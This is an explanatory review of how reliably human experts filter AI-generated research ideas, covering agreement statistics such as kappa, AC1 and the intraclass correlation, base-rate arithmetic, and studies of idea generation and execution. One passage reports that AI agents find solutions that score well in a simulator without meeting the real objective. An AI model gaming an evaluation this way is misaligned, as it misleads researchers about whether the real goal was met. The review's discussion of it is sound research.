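# Human experts as the filter for AI-generated hypotheses: reliability, cost and failure in scientific and creative work

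## What does it mean to filter machine-generated ideas by expert judgement?

Expert filtering means asking people with relevant knowledge to decide which outputs of an AI system deserve further work. These outputs, called candidates until they are judged, can be hypotheses, research ideas, proofs, molecules or pieces of creative writing. Funding panels and journal referees did similar work long before AI. Large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge quantities of text to write more of it, now produce candidates much faster than anyone can test them.

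A machine generates hypotheses, people filter them, and an experiment or some other check tests what is left. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) used Google's Co-Scientist, a system of cooperating AI agents, to look for new uses for existing drugs among about 78,000 pairings of 2,300 approved drugs with 34 types of cancer. The agents proposed hypotheses, criticised them and ranked them in a tournament. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, the researchers gave the thirty top-ranked drugs to oncologists, who picked five, favouring compounds that act on several disease pathways at once. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group of drugs that the oncologists had rejected, so it cannot show how much their judgement added to the machine's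 ranking.

Gottweis and colleagues call large-scale experimental validation infeasible, which rules out testing all thirty candidates, or all 78,000. Experiments in general use up samples and instrument time, and reactions and cell cultures cannot be rushed. *Scaling Science* (2026) treats this limit as the central problem of allocation in AI-driven research. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), observes that the cost of producing one more hypothesis is approaching zero while the cost of physically testing it mostly stays the same. The paper also considers two cheaper substitutes for experiments. Old data, such as health records, can suggest hypotheses and rule some out, but on its own it establishes only correlations, and what happened under past conditions is a poor guide to new ones. Simulations allow intervention, but they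 are often crude, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that score well in the simulator without meeting the real objective. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore use simulation as one more filter before the experiment.

In some fields, a computer can test the ideas, so experts don't have to judge each one. FunSearch, an early Google DeepMind system, paired a language model that writes programs with an evaluator that scores them automatically, so nobody had to read the failed programs. Mathematicians can similarly use formal verification, in which a program such as Lean checks a proof line by line. Fiction and most of biology, medicine and social science have no such evaluator.

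One might object that if machines reason well enough to generate good hypotheses, they should reason well enough to select them too. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, replies that inference cannot supply a measurement nobody has made, and that authority to act on a result has to come from an institution accountable for it. This is a better argument for keeping laboratories and institutions than for relying on experts to judge which ideas are promising, since that judgement is a kind of reasoning that a machine could in principle do.

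### Three jobs under one name

People who speak of experts "evaluating" AI output may mean any of three jobs.

One use of expert judgement is choosing what to test, as the oncologists did. If the experts let a bad candidate through, the experiment spent on it exposes the mistake, but a good candidate they reject is usually dropped without anyone learning that they were wrong. DeBardeleben adds that every project on a list may look plausible while all of them rest on the same mistaken assumption, which experts can't discover by judging any single candidate. He would reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the other projects.

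Declaring a result correct or new is a different job because there is often no later test. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, after posing about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model. Many of the proofs have formal versions in Lean. The others may still contain errors, and DeBardeleben counts independent review and correction among the steps that now limit progress. When a proof has no formal version, careful reading serves as the test, and any errors the reader misses enter the literature.

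Researchers also use expert ratings to train and compare AI systems. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to rate hypotheses that AI models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. They collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings and treated them as ground truth, the answers that count as correct. They then graded LLM judges, which are language models prompted to score or rank candidates, against these ratings. They also trained a reward model, which learns from human preferences to predict which of two candidates people would prefer. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of published papers, and turned the ratings into a benchmark for future AI reviewers.

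Experts' mistakes spread furthest when their ratings are used to train a model, because the model learns the raters' errors and fashions along with their knowledge. Small studies also add noise. Gottweis and colleagues had experts rank the output of four AI systems on eleven research goals, from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, which is close to the 2.5 that each system would average if the four were indistinguishable. The researchers describe the rankings as "subjective expert assessments, not objective ground truth", which seems right.

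### Reliability and validity

A judgement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. Different people can judge the same candidate (inter-rater agreement), or one person can judge it twice (test-retest reliability). A judgement is valid if it tracks what it is meant to measure, such as whether a drug works.

In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, a mathematical study of drug discovery, Scannell and Bosley (2016) define the *predictive validity* of a judgement as the degree to which its ranking of all the candidates would match a ranking by a later, more definitive measure if the samples were very large. The definition applies equally to a laboratory assay and to what they call the "gut feelings" of an expert medicinal chemist. The large-sample condition matters because averaging more opinions removes random error, and so improves reliability, but does not remove any error that all the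 opinions share.

Judgements must be reasonably consistent to be valid, but consistent judgements can still be wrong. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by design. They classified 46, 52 and 45 of the trials as parallel, meaning that each group of patients gets one treatment throughout, and any two evaluators agreed about 72% of the time. But Zec and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise rarer, more complicated designs, such as crossover and factorial trials, so part of that agreement came from a shared gap in their knowledge. DeBardeleben similarly warns that several AI models may endorse an idea because they share training data and failure modes.

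### Measuring agreement

*Percent agreement* is the share of candidates on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand but can be misleadingly high, because two raters who accept almost every candidate will agree on most of them even if they read none.

*Cohen's kappa* tries to subtract that kind of agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_a$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If one rater accepts a share $p_1$ of the candidates and the other accepts a share $p_2$, then $p_e = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

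*Gwet's AC1* has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. With two possible verdicts, that term is $p_e = 2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of ideas that the raters accept. It never exceeds one half, and it shrinks as the verdicts become more lopsided, while kappa's chance term grows.

Suppose two raters judge 100 ideas. Both call 85 sound and 1 flawed, and they disagree on the other 14, with each rater alone accepting seven. They agree on 86% of the ideas. Each rater accepted 92 ideas, so kappa's chance term is 0.92² + 0.08² = 0.853, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.05. AC1's chance term is 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.147, which gives an AC1 of about 0.84. The same verdicts therefore suggest very good agreement by AC1 but hardly any by kappa.

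Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it is common in real data. The table compares the example with other cases, some invented and some measured.

| Case | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 86% | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| Same agreement, but each rater accepts half | 86% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Two raters who each accept 92% at random | 85% | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| Zec and colleagues: do trials randomise individuals or communities? | 84% | 0.04 | 0.88 |
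| Zec and colleagues: is the trial of good quality? | 87% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Kim and colleagues: is the reviewer's criticism correct? | 86% | 0.28 | 0.82 |

In the two rows from Zec and colleagues, the same three people read the same 57 trials. Their agreement barely differs between the two questions, but kappa falls to 0.04 on the one where nearly every trial belongs in a single category. The low kappa therefore doesn't mean that the evaluators could not agree. Zec and colleagues conclude that researchers might always do well to use AC1.

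The row of random raters gives a reason to be cautious about a high AC1. Two people who each accept 92% of ideas at random get an AC1 of 0.83, almost the same as the raters in the example. Kappa is misleading as a description of how often the example's raters agree, but it reflects a problem that matters for a filter. Of the fifteen ideas that at least one rater called flawed, both raters called only one flawed. Both accept most ideas, and there is little sign that they can tell good ones from bad.

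The labels often attached to these numbers add to the problem. On a widely used scale, a kappa up to 0.20 is "slight" and one above 0.80 is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch, who proposed the scale, acknowledged that it was arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) warn against applying the labels to AC1. Kim and colleagues do so when they call their 0.82 almost perfect. Geijer and colleagues suggest reporting two or more measures, but printing the full table of verdicts would be better still.

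For scores on a scale, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that is due to real differences between candidates:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between candidates}}{\text{variance between candidates} + \text{unwanted variance}}$$

If the true quality of a set of ideas has a variance of 1, and a single expert's scores add random noise with a variance of 3, the ICC is 0.25. Averaging the scores of four experts whose noise is independent reduces the noise variance to 0.75 and raises the ICC to 0.57. A published ICC therefore means little unless readers know whether it describes one rater or the mean of several. The ICC also depends on the set of ideas, because the same experts will get a lower ICC when the ideas are all about equally good.

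In *Intraclass correlation*, Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) recommend reporting both the consistency and absolute-agreement versions of the coefficient when raters differ systematically. If one referee always scores two points below another, the consistency version ignores the gap because both rank the ideas alike, while the absolute-agreement version counts it as error. Ranking matters if a laboratory will test the best five ideas, and absolute scores matter if it will test every idea that scores above 7.

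*Pairwise agreement* is how often two judges prefer the same candidate from a pair, so it doesn't require a rating scale. Judges choosing at random would agree 50% of the time; Bao and colleagues measured 61% between independent conference reviewers. The measure suits reward models, which learn from preferences, but it counts slight and strong preferences equally.

### False positives, false negatives and the base rate

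Agreement statistics compare judges only with each other, so measuring judges' accuracy requires counting their errors. A false positive is a bad candidate that the filter accepts, and a false negative is a good one that it rejects. The damage from each kind of error depends on the base rate, the share of good candidates in the pool before filtering.

If 20 of 1,000 candidates are good, and an expert judges both good and bad ones correctly 80% of the time, the expert will pass 16 of the good ones. The expert will also pass 20% of the 980 bad ones, which is 196. Of the 212 candidates that go forward, only 16, or 7.5%, are good, even though the expert is fairly capable.

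The filter still helped, raising the share of good candidates from 2% to 7.5%. Overall accuracy would not show this improvement, because a person who rejected all 1,000 without looking would be right 98% of the time and find none of the good ones.

Scannell and Bosley write the same arithmetic as odds. The ratio of good to bad candidates after a filter equals the ratio before it, multiplied by the true positive rate (the share of good candidates accepted) over the false positive rate (the share of bad ones accepted). In the example, 20/980 times 0.8/0.2 gives 16/196. When good candidates are rare, the share of accepted candidates that are good depends mostly on how many bad ones the expert rejects. An expert who accepted every good candidate but still accepted 20% of the bad ones would raise that share only to about 9%. If the expert still missed a fifth of the good candidates but accepted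 only 5% of the bad ones, the share would be about 25%.

Requiring a second expert's approval also raises the share of approved candidates that are good to about 25%, provided the two experts make their errors independently. However, requiring both approvals eliminates roughly 7 of the 20 good candidates. If the experts tend to make the same errors, the second approval improves the share much less than this calculation predicts.

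Generating more candidates can lower the share of good ones among those an expert passes. If a further thousand candidates contain only 5 good ones, the original expert passes 4 of them along with 199 bad ones, and the yield falls back to 2%. In Scannell and Bosley's model of drug discovery, where good candidates are also rare, raising the correlation between a screening method and the final outcome by 0.1 could offset a tenfold, sometimes a hundredfold, difference in the number of candidates the method can process.

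These numbers are rarely known for real filters. Nobody knows the base rate of good ideas in a new batch of machine-written hypotheses, and the false negatives are hard to count because finding the 4 good ideas among the 788 the expert rejected would mean testing the rejects.

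## How consistent are experts with one another and with themselves?

Experts' consistency is easier to measure than their errors, because nobody has to test the ideas in an experiment. Low consistency is a serious problem in itself because, if an idea's score depends mostly on who read it, a laboratory that tests the top-scoring ideas is choosing them partly by chance.

### The 2024 ideation study

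Much of the research on this question goes back to an experiment with language models that are now long out of date. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) tested whether an LLM could produce research ideas as good as those of working researchers. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and gave each of them ten days to write one idea. The ideas had to be about prompting, which means changing a language model's instructions to get better results. Each researcher chose one of seven topics, such as coding, bias or factual accuracy, and an LLM agent supplied an idea on the same topic, so that a preference for certain topics could not favour either side.

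The agent looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic and dropped the duplicates, which left about 200. It then ranked these by comparing them in pairs. Reviewers saw 49 ideas from each of three conditions: the human ideas, the agent's top-ranked ideas, and ideas Si picked by hand from the agent's output. Only 17 of Si's 49 picks were also among the agent's top-ranked ideas.

Reviewers might reward polished prose, or recognise an AI's style and mark it down. To prevent this, the humans and the AI filled in the same template, with sections for the problem, motivation, method, step-by-step experiment plan and fallback. An LLM then rewrote every idea in one style, and Si checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

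The 79 reviewers were mostly doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and 72 of them had reviewed for major AI conferences or journals. They scored each idea from 1 to 10 on five scales, with written definitions for the numbers, without knowing who or what had produced it. They wrote 298 reviews, two to four for each idea. The table gives the average scores; reviews of the 17 shared ideas count in both AI columns.

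| Scale | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ones for novelty, and the difference was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues counted every review separately, averaged the reviews of each idea, or compared each reviewer's scores for the two kinds of idea. The AI ideas also scored higher for excitement, and that difference was significant in two of these three analyses. They scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

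The human writers probably did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49, 37 thought up a new idea for the study, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The scores are also opinions about projects that nobody had yet carried out, so they don't show which ideas would have worked.

Si and colleagues then measured how far the reviewers agreed. Few reviewers scored the same ideas, which makes the usual agreement statistics hard to apply, so the researchers randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of all the ideas, then checked how often the other half's scores put those ideas on the same side. The reviewers' *balanced accuracy*, the average of the success rates for the top and bottom groups, was 56.1% over 20 random splits. Random scoring would give 50%.

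Agreement among Si and colleagues' reviewers was very low, especially as the measure leaves out the middling ideas, on which agreement should be hardest. On the same measure, agreement was 66.0% in the 2021 consistency experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that had separate groups of reviewers assess the same submissions, and 71.9% for about 1,200 submissions on language models to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, in 2024. Si and colleagues think their figure is lower because conference reviewers read finished papers with results, while their reviewers had only proposals. This is plausible, though ICLR reviewers can also read one another's reviews and revise their scores, which may have raised the agreement there. Even the conference figures aren't impressive, since the two groups at NeurIPS disagreed on about one in three of the supposedly clear-cut papers.

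The novelty result is statistically solid even though the reviewers barely agreed, because individual errors mostly cancel in an average over more than a hundred reviews. The study therefore shows that these reviewers found the AI ideas more novel on average, but it provides very little information about which of the 49 was the most novel. Averages are enough to compare two systems, but a filter has to pick individual ideas, and the reviews were far too noisy for that.

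### How many ratings does an idea need?

The obvious remedy for noisy ratings is to collect more, and a reanalysis of the 2024 data makes it possible to estimate how many are needed. To set a human standard for their AI judges, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, used 228 ratings of the 49 human ideas and the 49 ideas the agent had ranked highest, or 2.3 ratings per idea. They randomly split each idea's ratings into two halves, averaged each half, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the halves, which is 1 if both put the ideas in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For novelty, the correlation averaged 0.262 over 2,000 random splits.

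This figure describes half a panel, which usually meant a single reviewer. The full panel is more reliable, and the *Spearman–Brown formula* estimates by how much. If one measurement has reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ such measurements has reliability

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

The formula follows from the definition of the intraclass correlation. If real differences between ideas have variance $T$ and each rating adds independent noise with variance $E$, one rating has reliability $T/(T+E)$ and the average of $k$ ratings has reliability $T/(T+E/k)$. Writing the second in terms of the first gives the formula.

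A full panel is two halves, so $k$ is 2 and the reliability of the novelty scores is 2 × 0.262 / 1.262, or about 0.42. So if an idea's average novelty score is two points above the mean, the best guess is that a very large panel would score it only about 0.8 points above the mean.

Working backwards from 0.42 for an average of 2.3 ratings, a single rating has a reliability of about 0.23. The formula then predicts what larger panels would achieve:

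| Ratings per idea | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reliability | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 13 ratings per idea, or about 13,000 reviews for a batch of 1,000 machine-written ideas. The first few ratings help most, since going from one to five raises reliability by 0.37 and the next eight add only 0.20.

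The estimate of 13 ratings is rough. The Spearman–Brown formula strictly applies to ordinary correlations between equivalent halves. Yu and colleagues point out that they used it on a rank correlation, that the halves were often unequal, and that the number of ratings varied from idea to idea. Sampling error matters more, since their 95% interval for the full panel's reliability runs from 0.11 to 0.61. Under the same formula, the number of ratings needed could be as low as 6 or higher than 70.

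Reviewers agreed less about feasibility. The two halves of the panel correlated at only 0.123, which gives a full-panel reliability of 0.22 and means each idea would need about 33 ratings. The interval for that reliability includes zero, so these reviewers may have had no common view of feasibility, in which case no number of them would have been enough.

### Why some groups agree and others don't

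Later studies have found both worse and much better agreement than this. Some of the worst agreement was in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). AI systems planned a study using public data on gene activity to predict which lung-cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. Some of the systems could use a package of ready-made instructions and analysis modules published by the researchers' employer. Two experts rated the 21 plans on a 7-point scale without knowing which system had written each one. The ICC for overall quality was −0.15.

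The ICC estimates a share of variance, which can't be negative, but an estimate from a small sample can fall below zero. This happens when the plans' average scores vary less than the experts' disagreements alone would produce. The two experts were only 0.67 points apart on average. All 21 plans answered the same task and the two groups of plans averaged 5.1 and 5.5, so there was little real difference for the experts to detect. The negative ICC is a reason not to rank these plans by their scores, but it isn't good evidence that the two experts would disagree about a more varied set.

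Agreement can be low on questions of fact too. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) had several systems generate astronomy questions from papers published before a cut-off date, then checked later papers to see what became of each question. Two annotators read the abstracts and classified 90 questions as answered, partly addressed, posed by other scientists but still open, or ignored. They also judged whether each question's premise had held up. On each task they agreed in fewer than half of the cases, with a kappa of 0.17, even though Mao had supplied ordered decision steps and worked examples.

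Mao attributes the low agreement to the categories. Anyone can look up whether later papers exist, but deciding whether they "answer" a question or only partly address it requires a standard for how much evidence is enough, and the annotators had to supply their own. The choice of annotators may matter just as much. One was a non-expert who had written one of the submissions being tested, and the other was a professional annotation team that Mao had commissioned. The kappa of 0.17 between them is therefore weak evidence of how far two astronomers would agree.

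In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers that language models had written to invented messages about mental-health problems. They used eight 5-point scales with a detailed description for every score, after spending 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on examples. Agreement was still low. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and it was 0.27 for all scales together. A lack of expertise doesn't explain this result, and neither does a small sample, since the 95% interval for the combined figure was narrow (0.25 to 0.29). The psychiatrists disagreed most on answers about psychosis and suicide, and least on those about attention deficit disorder.

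The lowest ICC was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer acknowledged the limits of what an AI can do. The psychiatrist whom Jafari and colleagues call Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Rater C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that Rater A gave a 4. Each rater was consistent, but interviews showed that they used different rules. Rater C gave high marks only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not from a professional. For Rater A, it was enough that the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

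The interviews also showed broader differences. Rater A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, Rater B whether it would keep a person engaged enough to seek help, and Rater C whether it suited the user's culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement is principled. This is convincing for the boundaries scale but less clear for the others, partly because they interpret their data inconsistently. They describe every scale as running from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), but take Rater C's unusually high scores on the two harm scales as a sign that Rater C saw more harm. If 5 meant "best" on those scales too, Rater C saw less harm than the others, which would not fit a uniformly strict outlook.

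Psychiatrists also disagree about patients they have met. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the standard diagnostic manual, DSM-5, in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. Some of psychiatrists' disagreement about AI answers may therefore be typical of the profession and have little to do with AI.

At the other extreme, three graduate students scored 446 survey articles, which summarise the research in a field, for *DeepSurvey-Bench* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026). Their agreement was 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two raters and numerical scales. The seven 5-point scales covered fairly concrete qualities that a careful reader can look for in the text, such as whether a survey states its objectives, compares the advantages and disadvantages of methods, and identifies gaps in the research. But people had written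 the surveys, and finished articles give a rater much more to go on than untested ideas, so this agreement doesn't show that the same students would agree on whether a proposed experiment is promising.

Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, report a test that is closer to filtering. Two annotators compared pairs of research proposals, one written by an AI system and the other reconstructed by an LLM from a funded project and its publications. They agreed on which proposal was likely to have more impact in 80% of cases (kappa 0.63) and on which was more original in 87% (kappa 0.77). This was a side check on a subset of the proposals. The two proposals in each pair may also have differed widely, which would make agreement easier. When an AI model trained to predict citations compared proposals from systems without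 special training with the reconstructed ones, it almost always preferred the reconstructed ones.

| Study | What people judged | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Quality of 21 lung-cancer research plans | 2 experts | ICC −0.15 |
| Mao | Whether later papers answered 90 astronomy questions | 1 non-expert, 1 annotation team | kappa 0.17 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Safety and quality of 360 mental-health answers | 3 psychiatrists | ICC 0.27 |
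| Kargupta and colleagues | Which of two proposals has more impact, or is more original | 2 annotators | kappa 0.63 and 0.77 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Academic value of 446 survey articles | 3 graduate students | alpha 0.84 |

These studies used different statistics on different material, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, and none of them varied one condition while holding the others fixed. Still, sample size and a lack of variety explain much of the lung-cancer result, but not the psychiatrists' disagreement. Asking about facts was not enough to produce agreement in astronomy, nor was using detailed scales in psychiatry.

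The psychiatrists and the graduate students differed most clearly in how much their rating scales left them to decide. The students could check whether a survey article compared its methods, but the psychiatrists interpreted "adequate boundaries" in different ways. This is a problem for using experts as filters, because the qualities people most want them to judge, such as promise and importance, are the hardest to define by what is visible on the page. A narrow rubric can produce agreement by having raters answer an easier question than whether an idea is promising.

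### The same expert, twice

Two experts may disagree because they hold different settled views, or because each expert's scores vary from day to day. Telling these explanations apart requires having the same expert rate the same item more than once.

Researchers at Duke University collected such ratings in two waves from 63 scientists in six departments, including biomedical engineering, computer science and sociology. In each wave, every scientist rated six AI-generated ideas and one *control idea*, a summary of a real published paper from their own field by other authors. The control idea was the same in both waves. An LLM had put all seven ideas into the same format, and they appeared in random order.

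The test-retest ICC for the overall quality of the control idea was 0.586, usually called moderate. The researchers also report 0.74, which matches the Spearman–Brown estimate for the average of a person's two ratings. Even 0.586 may overstate the scientists' consistency, because different people rated different control ideas. A scientist who gives nearly every idea an 8 and another who gives nearly every idea a 4 both look consistent in this design, although neither distinguishes good ideas from bad.

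The *smallest detectable change* is easier to interpret. It is the smallest difference between one person's two scores that random variation is unlikely to explain, at the usual 95% level. Here it was 4.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. If a scientist gives an idea a 5 today and a 1 or a 9 later, noise alone could explain the difference. So one rating from one scientist is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting an idea.

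Originality, clarity, applicability and the other criteria had roughly the same influence on the scientists' overall scores between the waves, and none of the weights changed significantly. The noise seems to come mainly from how a scientist applies the criteria on a given day.

The Duke researchers also examined how this inconsistency affects an AI system tuned on human ratings. Their system generated 100 ideas for each scientist and chose six for the first wave, using weights for each criterion that the researchers had set by hand. They then fitted new weights to the first-wave ratings of 41 faculty members, and the system used the new weights to choose six ideas for the second wave. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher, but the scores of the unchanged control ideas rose by 0.44 points over the same period. When the researchers subtracted each scientist's change on the control from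 their change on the AI ideas, the average difference was −0.16 points, so the new selection showed no improvement relative to the control.

If scientists score more generously the second time, any system tested second will seem to have improved. A repeated control can detect this, but studies that collect ratings only once have no such check. The tuning may still have worked, because the 95% interval for the corrected change, −0.77 to 0.45, includes the original gain of 0.29. The correction also depends on a single control idea per person, whose score is very noisy. And it assumes that the scientists' standards shifted equally for all ideas, although the control ideas came from published, cited papers and already scored well above the AI ideas.

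There is also some doubt about whether scores rose at all. An earlier version of the study, with 57 participants, reported a significant average rise of 0.61 points for the control ideas (P = 0.005). In the later version, with 63 participants, the rise was 0.44 points and no longer significant (P = 0.121), though P ranged from 0.036 to 0.226 depending on how the researchers treated outliers. When 24 other researchers rated the same seven ideas twice, their scores rose by only 0.13 points, which was also not significant. The Duke researchers take this as a sign that familiarity with the survey does not inflate scores, but it equally suggests that standards were not rising in general. A shared drift in one direction is therefore not well established, although the large random differences between one person's two scores are.

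### What raises agreement

There is little evidence that training solves the problem. The psychiatrists did not reach acceptable agreement after their 90-minute session, and without a comparison group that skipped it, there is no way to tell whether it helped at all. Jafari and colleagues concede that longer or repeated training might have made the scores more alike on the surface. Training can teach Rater A to apply Rater C's rule, but that improves the ratings only if the rule is right, and agreement statistics don't measure whether it is.

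Clearer rubrics have not consistently produced high agreement. Si and colleagues defined the numbers on their scales and got 56% agreement, and Mao supplied worked examples and got a kappa of 0.17. The survey articles show that raters can agree very well on concrete criteria, but none of these studies had the same raters score the same candidates with both a vague rubric and a precise one, so they can't show how much the rubric contributes.

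Pairwise comparison has a clearer rationale, because some raters are more generous than others. Across all eight scales, Rater A's scores averaged 4.19 and Rater C's averaged 3.64. A constant gap like this doesn't affect the result when each rater only has to say which of two candidates is better. Si and colleagues got a similar benefit by comparing scores given by the same reviewer, and the AI ideas' lead in novelty grew slightly, from 0.80 to 0.94 points.

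The annotators who compared pairs of proposals agreed well, but comparing pairs doesn't guarantee agreement, since independent conference reviewers agree on only about 61% of pairs. Rater C gave 92% of answers the same score for boundaries, and so hardly distinguished between them. Comparisons also show only which candidate is better, so a laboratory could identify the best of a thousand ideas without learning that all of them are bad.

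Larger panels have the best support, though that support is mostly mathematical. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the overall ICC from 0.27 to 0.53, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. However, the formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent and scattered around a common answer. When experts follow different rules, the average depends on who was invited. Rater A's average score for boundaries was 3.82 and Rater C's was 2.13. A panel of two psychiatrists like A and one like C would give the answers an average of about 3.3, while a panel of one like A and two like C would give them about 2.7. The average from a hundred psychiatrists would be very stable, but it would still depend on how many of them thought like A.

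Jafari and colleagues therefore argue that people who train or test AI systems should keep experts' separate judgements instead of averaging them. An average of A's and C's scores represents a standard that neither psychiatrist holds, and a model trained on it learns that standard. Averaging also hides disagreement when experts filter research ideas. An idea that two experts both score 5 has the same average as one they score 9 and 1, but the second idea has an enthusiastic supporter and a critic who may have found a fatal flaw. If a test is cheap, the second idea may well deserve it more than the one both experts found mediocre.

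A 9 and a 1 can also be noise. The smallest detectable change when one scientist rates the same idea twice is 4.4 points, so large gaps between two scientists will often mean nothing, and readers cannot tell from the scores alone whether a disagreement is real. Asking the experts for reasons helps. In the 2024 study, 80 of the 298 reviews included links to existing papers to show that an idea was not new. If one reviewer gives an idea a 9 for novelty and another gives it a 2 with a link to a paper that already does the same thing, someone should read the paper instead of averaging the scores.

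## Do expert ratings predict which ideas will work?

Disagreement between experts would matter less if their average rating still predicted which ideas succeed. Testing this requires carrying out the ideas, including those that reviewers disliked, and comparing the results with the ratings. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, using ideas that reviewers had already scored in the 2024 ideation study.

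### The execution study

Si and colleagues recruited researchers in natural language processing, asked which topics they preferred, and assigned each person a random idea on one of those topics, so nobody could choose the idea that looked most promising. Forty-three people finished, 19 with a human idea and 24 with an idea from the AI agent, without knowing which kind they had. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They could change details such as the datasets or the baselines (existing methods used for comparison), but not the proposed method.

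Fifty-eight reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, read the papers and the code and wrote 181 reviews, four or five for each project. They used much the same scales as in 2024, but now judged how effective the method had been in the experiments, not how effective they expected it to be. A 3 meant the method mostly matched the baselines, and a 5 meant mixed results.

| Scale (1–10) | Human ideas: before | After | Change | AI ideas: before | After | Change |
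|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

Execution erased the AI ideas' lead, as their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four scales. The human ideas finished ahead, but not by a statistically significant margin on any scale when each idea counts once. The difference becomes significant for excitement, effectiveness and overall quality if every review counts separately, but four or five reviews of one project are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general, so this does not establish that the human ideas were better. Both groups' average overall scores were below 4, the score that meant "not good enough" for a major AI conference.

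The design has two weaknesses. Of the 66 people who started, 23 dropped out. Si and colleagues attribute all but one of the withdrawals to personal reasons, but losing a third of the participants can unbalance randomly assigned groups. Participants given human ideas also worked on them for longer, averaging 113 hours against 94 for those given AI ideas. Poor execution is still unlikely to explain the fall in the AI ideas' scores, because reviewers rated the two groups almost identically on code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

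For filtering, it matters more that the higher-rated ideas within each group hardly turned out better than the others. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17 for the AI ideas and 0.02 for the human ones. For overall scores it was −0.09 and 0.16, and for novelty it was close to zero in both groups. AI ideas that excited reviewers more beforehand tended to excite them less afterwards (correlation −0.32).

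These figures are very uncertain because there were so few ideas. A correlation of 0.17 among 24 ideas is compatible with a true value between about −0.25 and 0.54, and the −0.32 is compatible with a true value of zero. The study provides no evidence that the ratings predicted success, but they may still have been moderately useful.

Some of the weakness must come from noise, because unreliable ratings can't correlate strongly with anything. If the ratings have reliability $\rho_x$ and the outcome scores have reliability $\rho_y$, then

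$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x \rho_y}$$

The reliability of the 2024 novelty scores was about 0.42. Even if outcomes were measured with perfect reliability, the observed correlation between the novelty scores and outcomes could be at most √0.42, or about 0.65. Noise of this size would weaken a strong correlation but not eliminate it.

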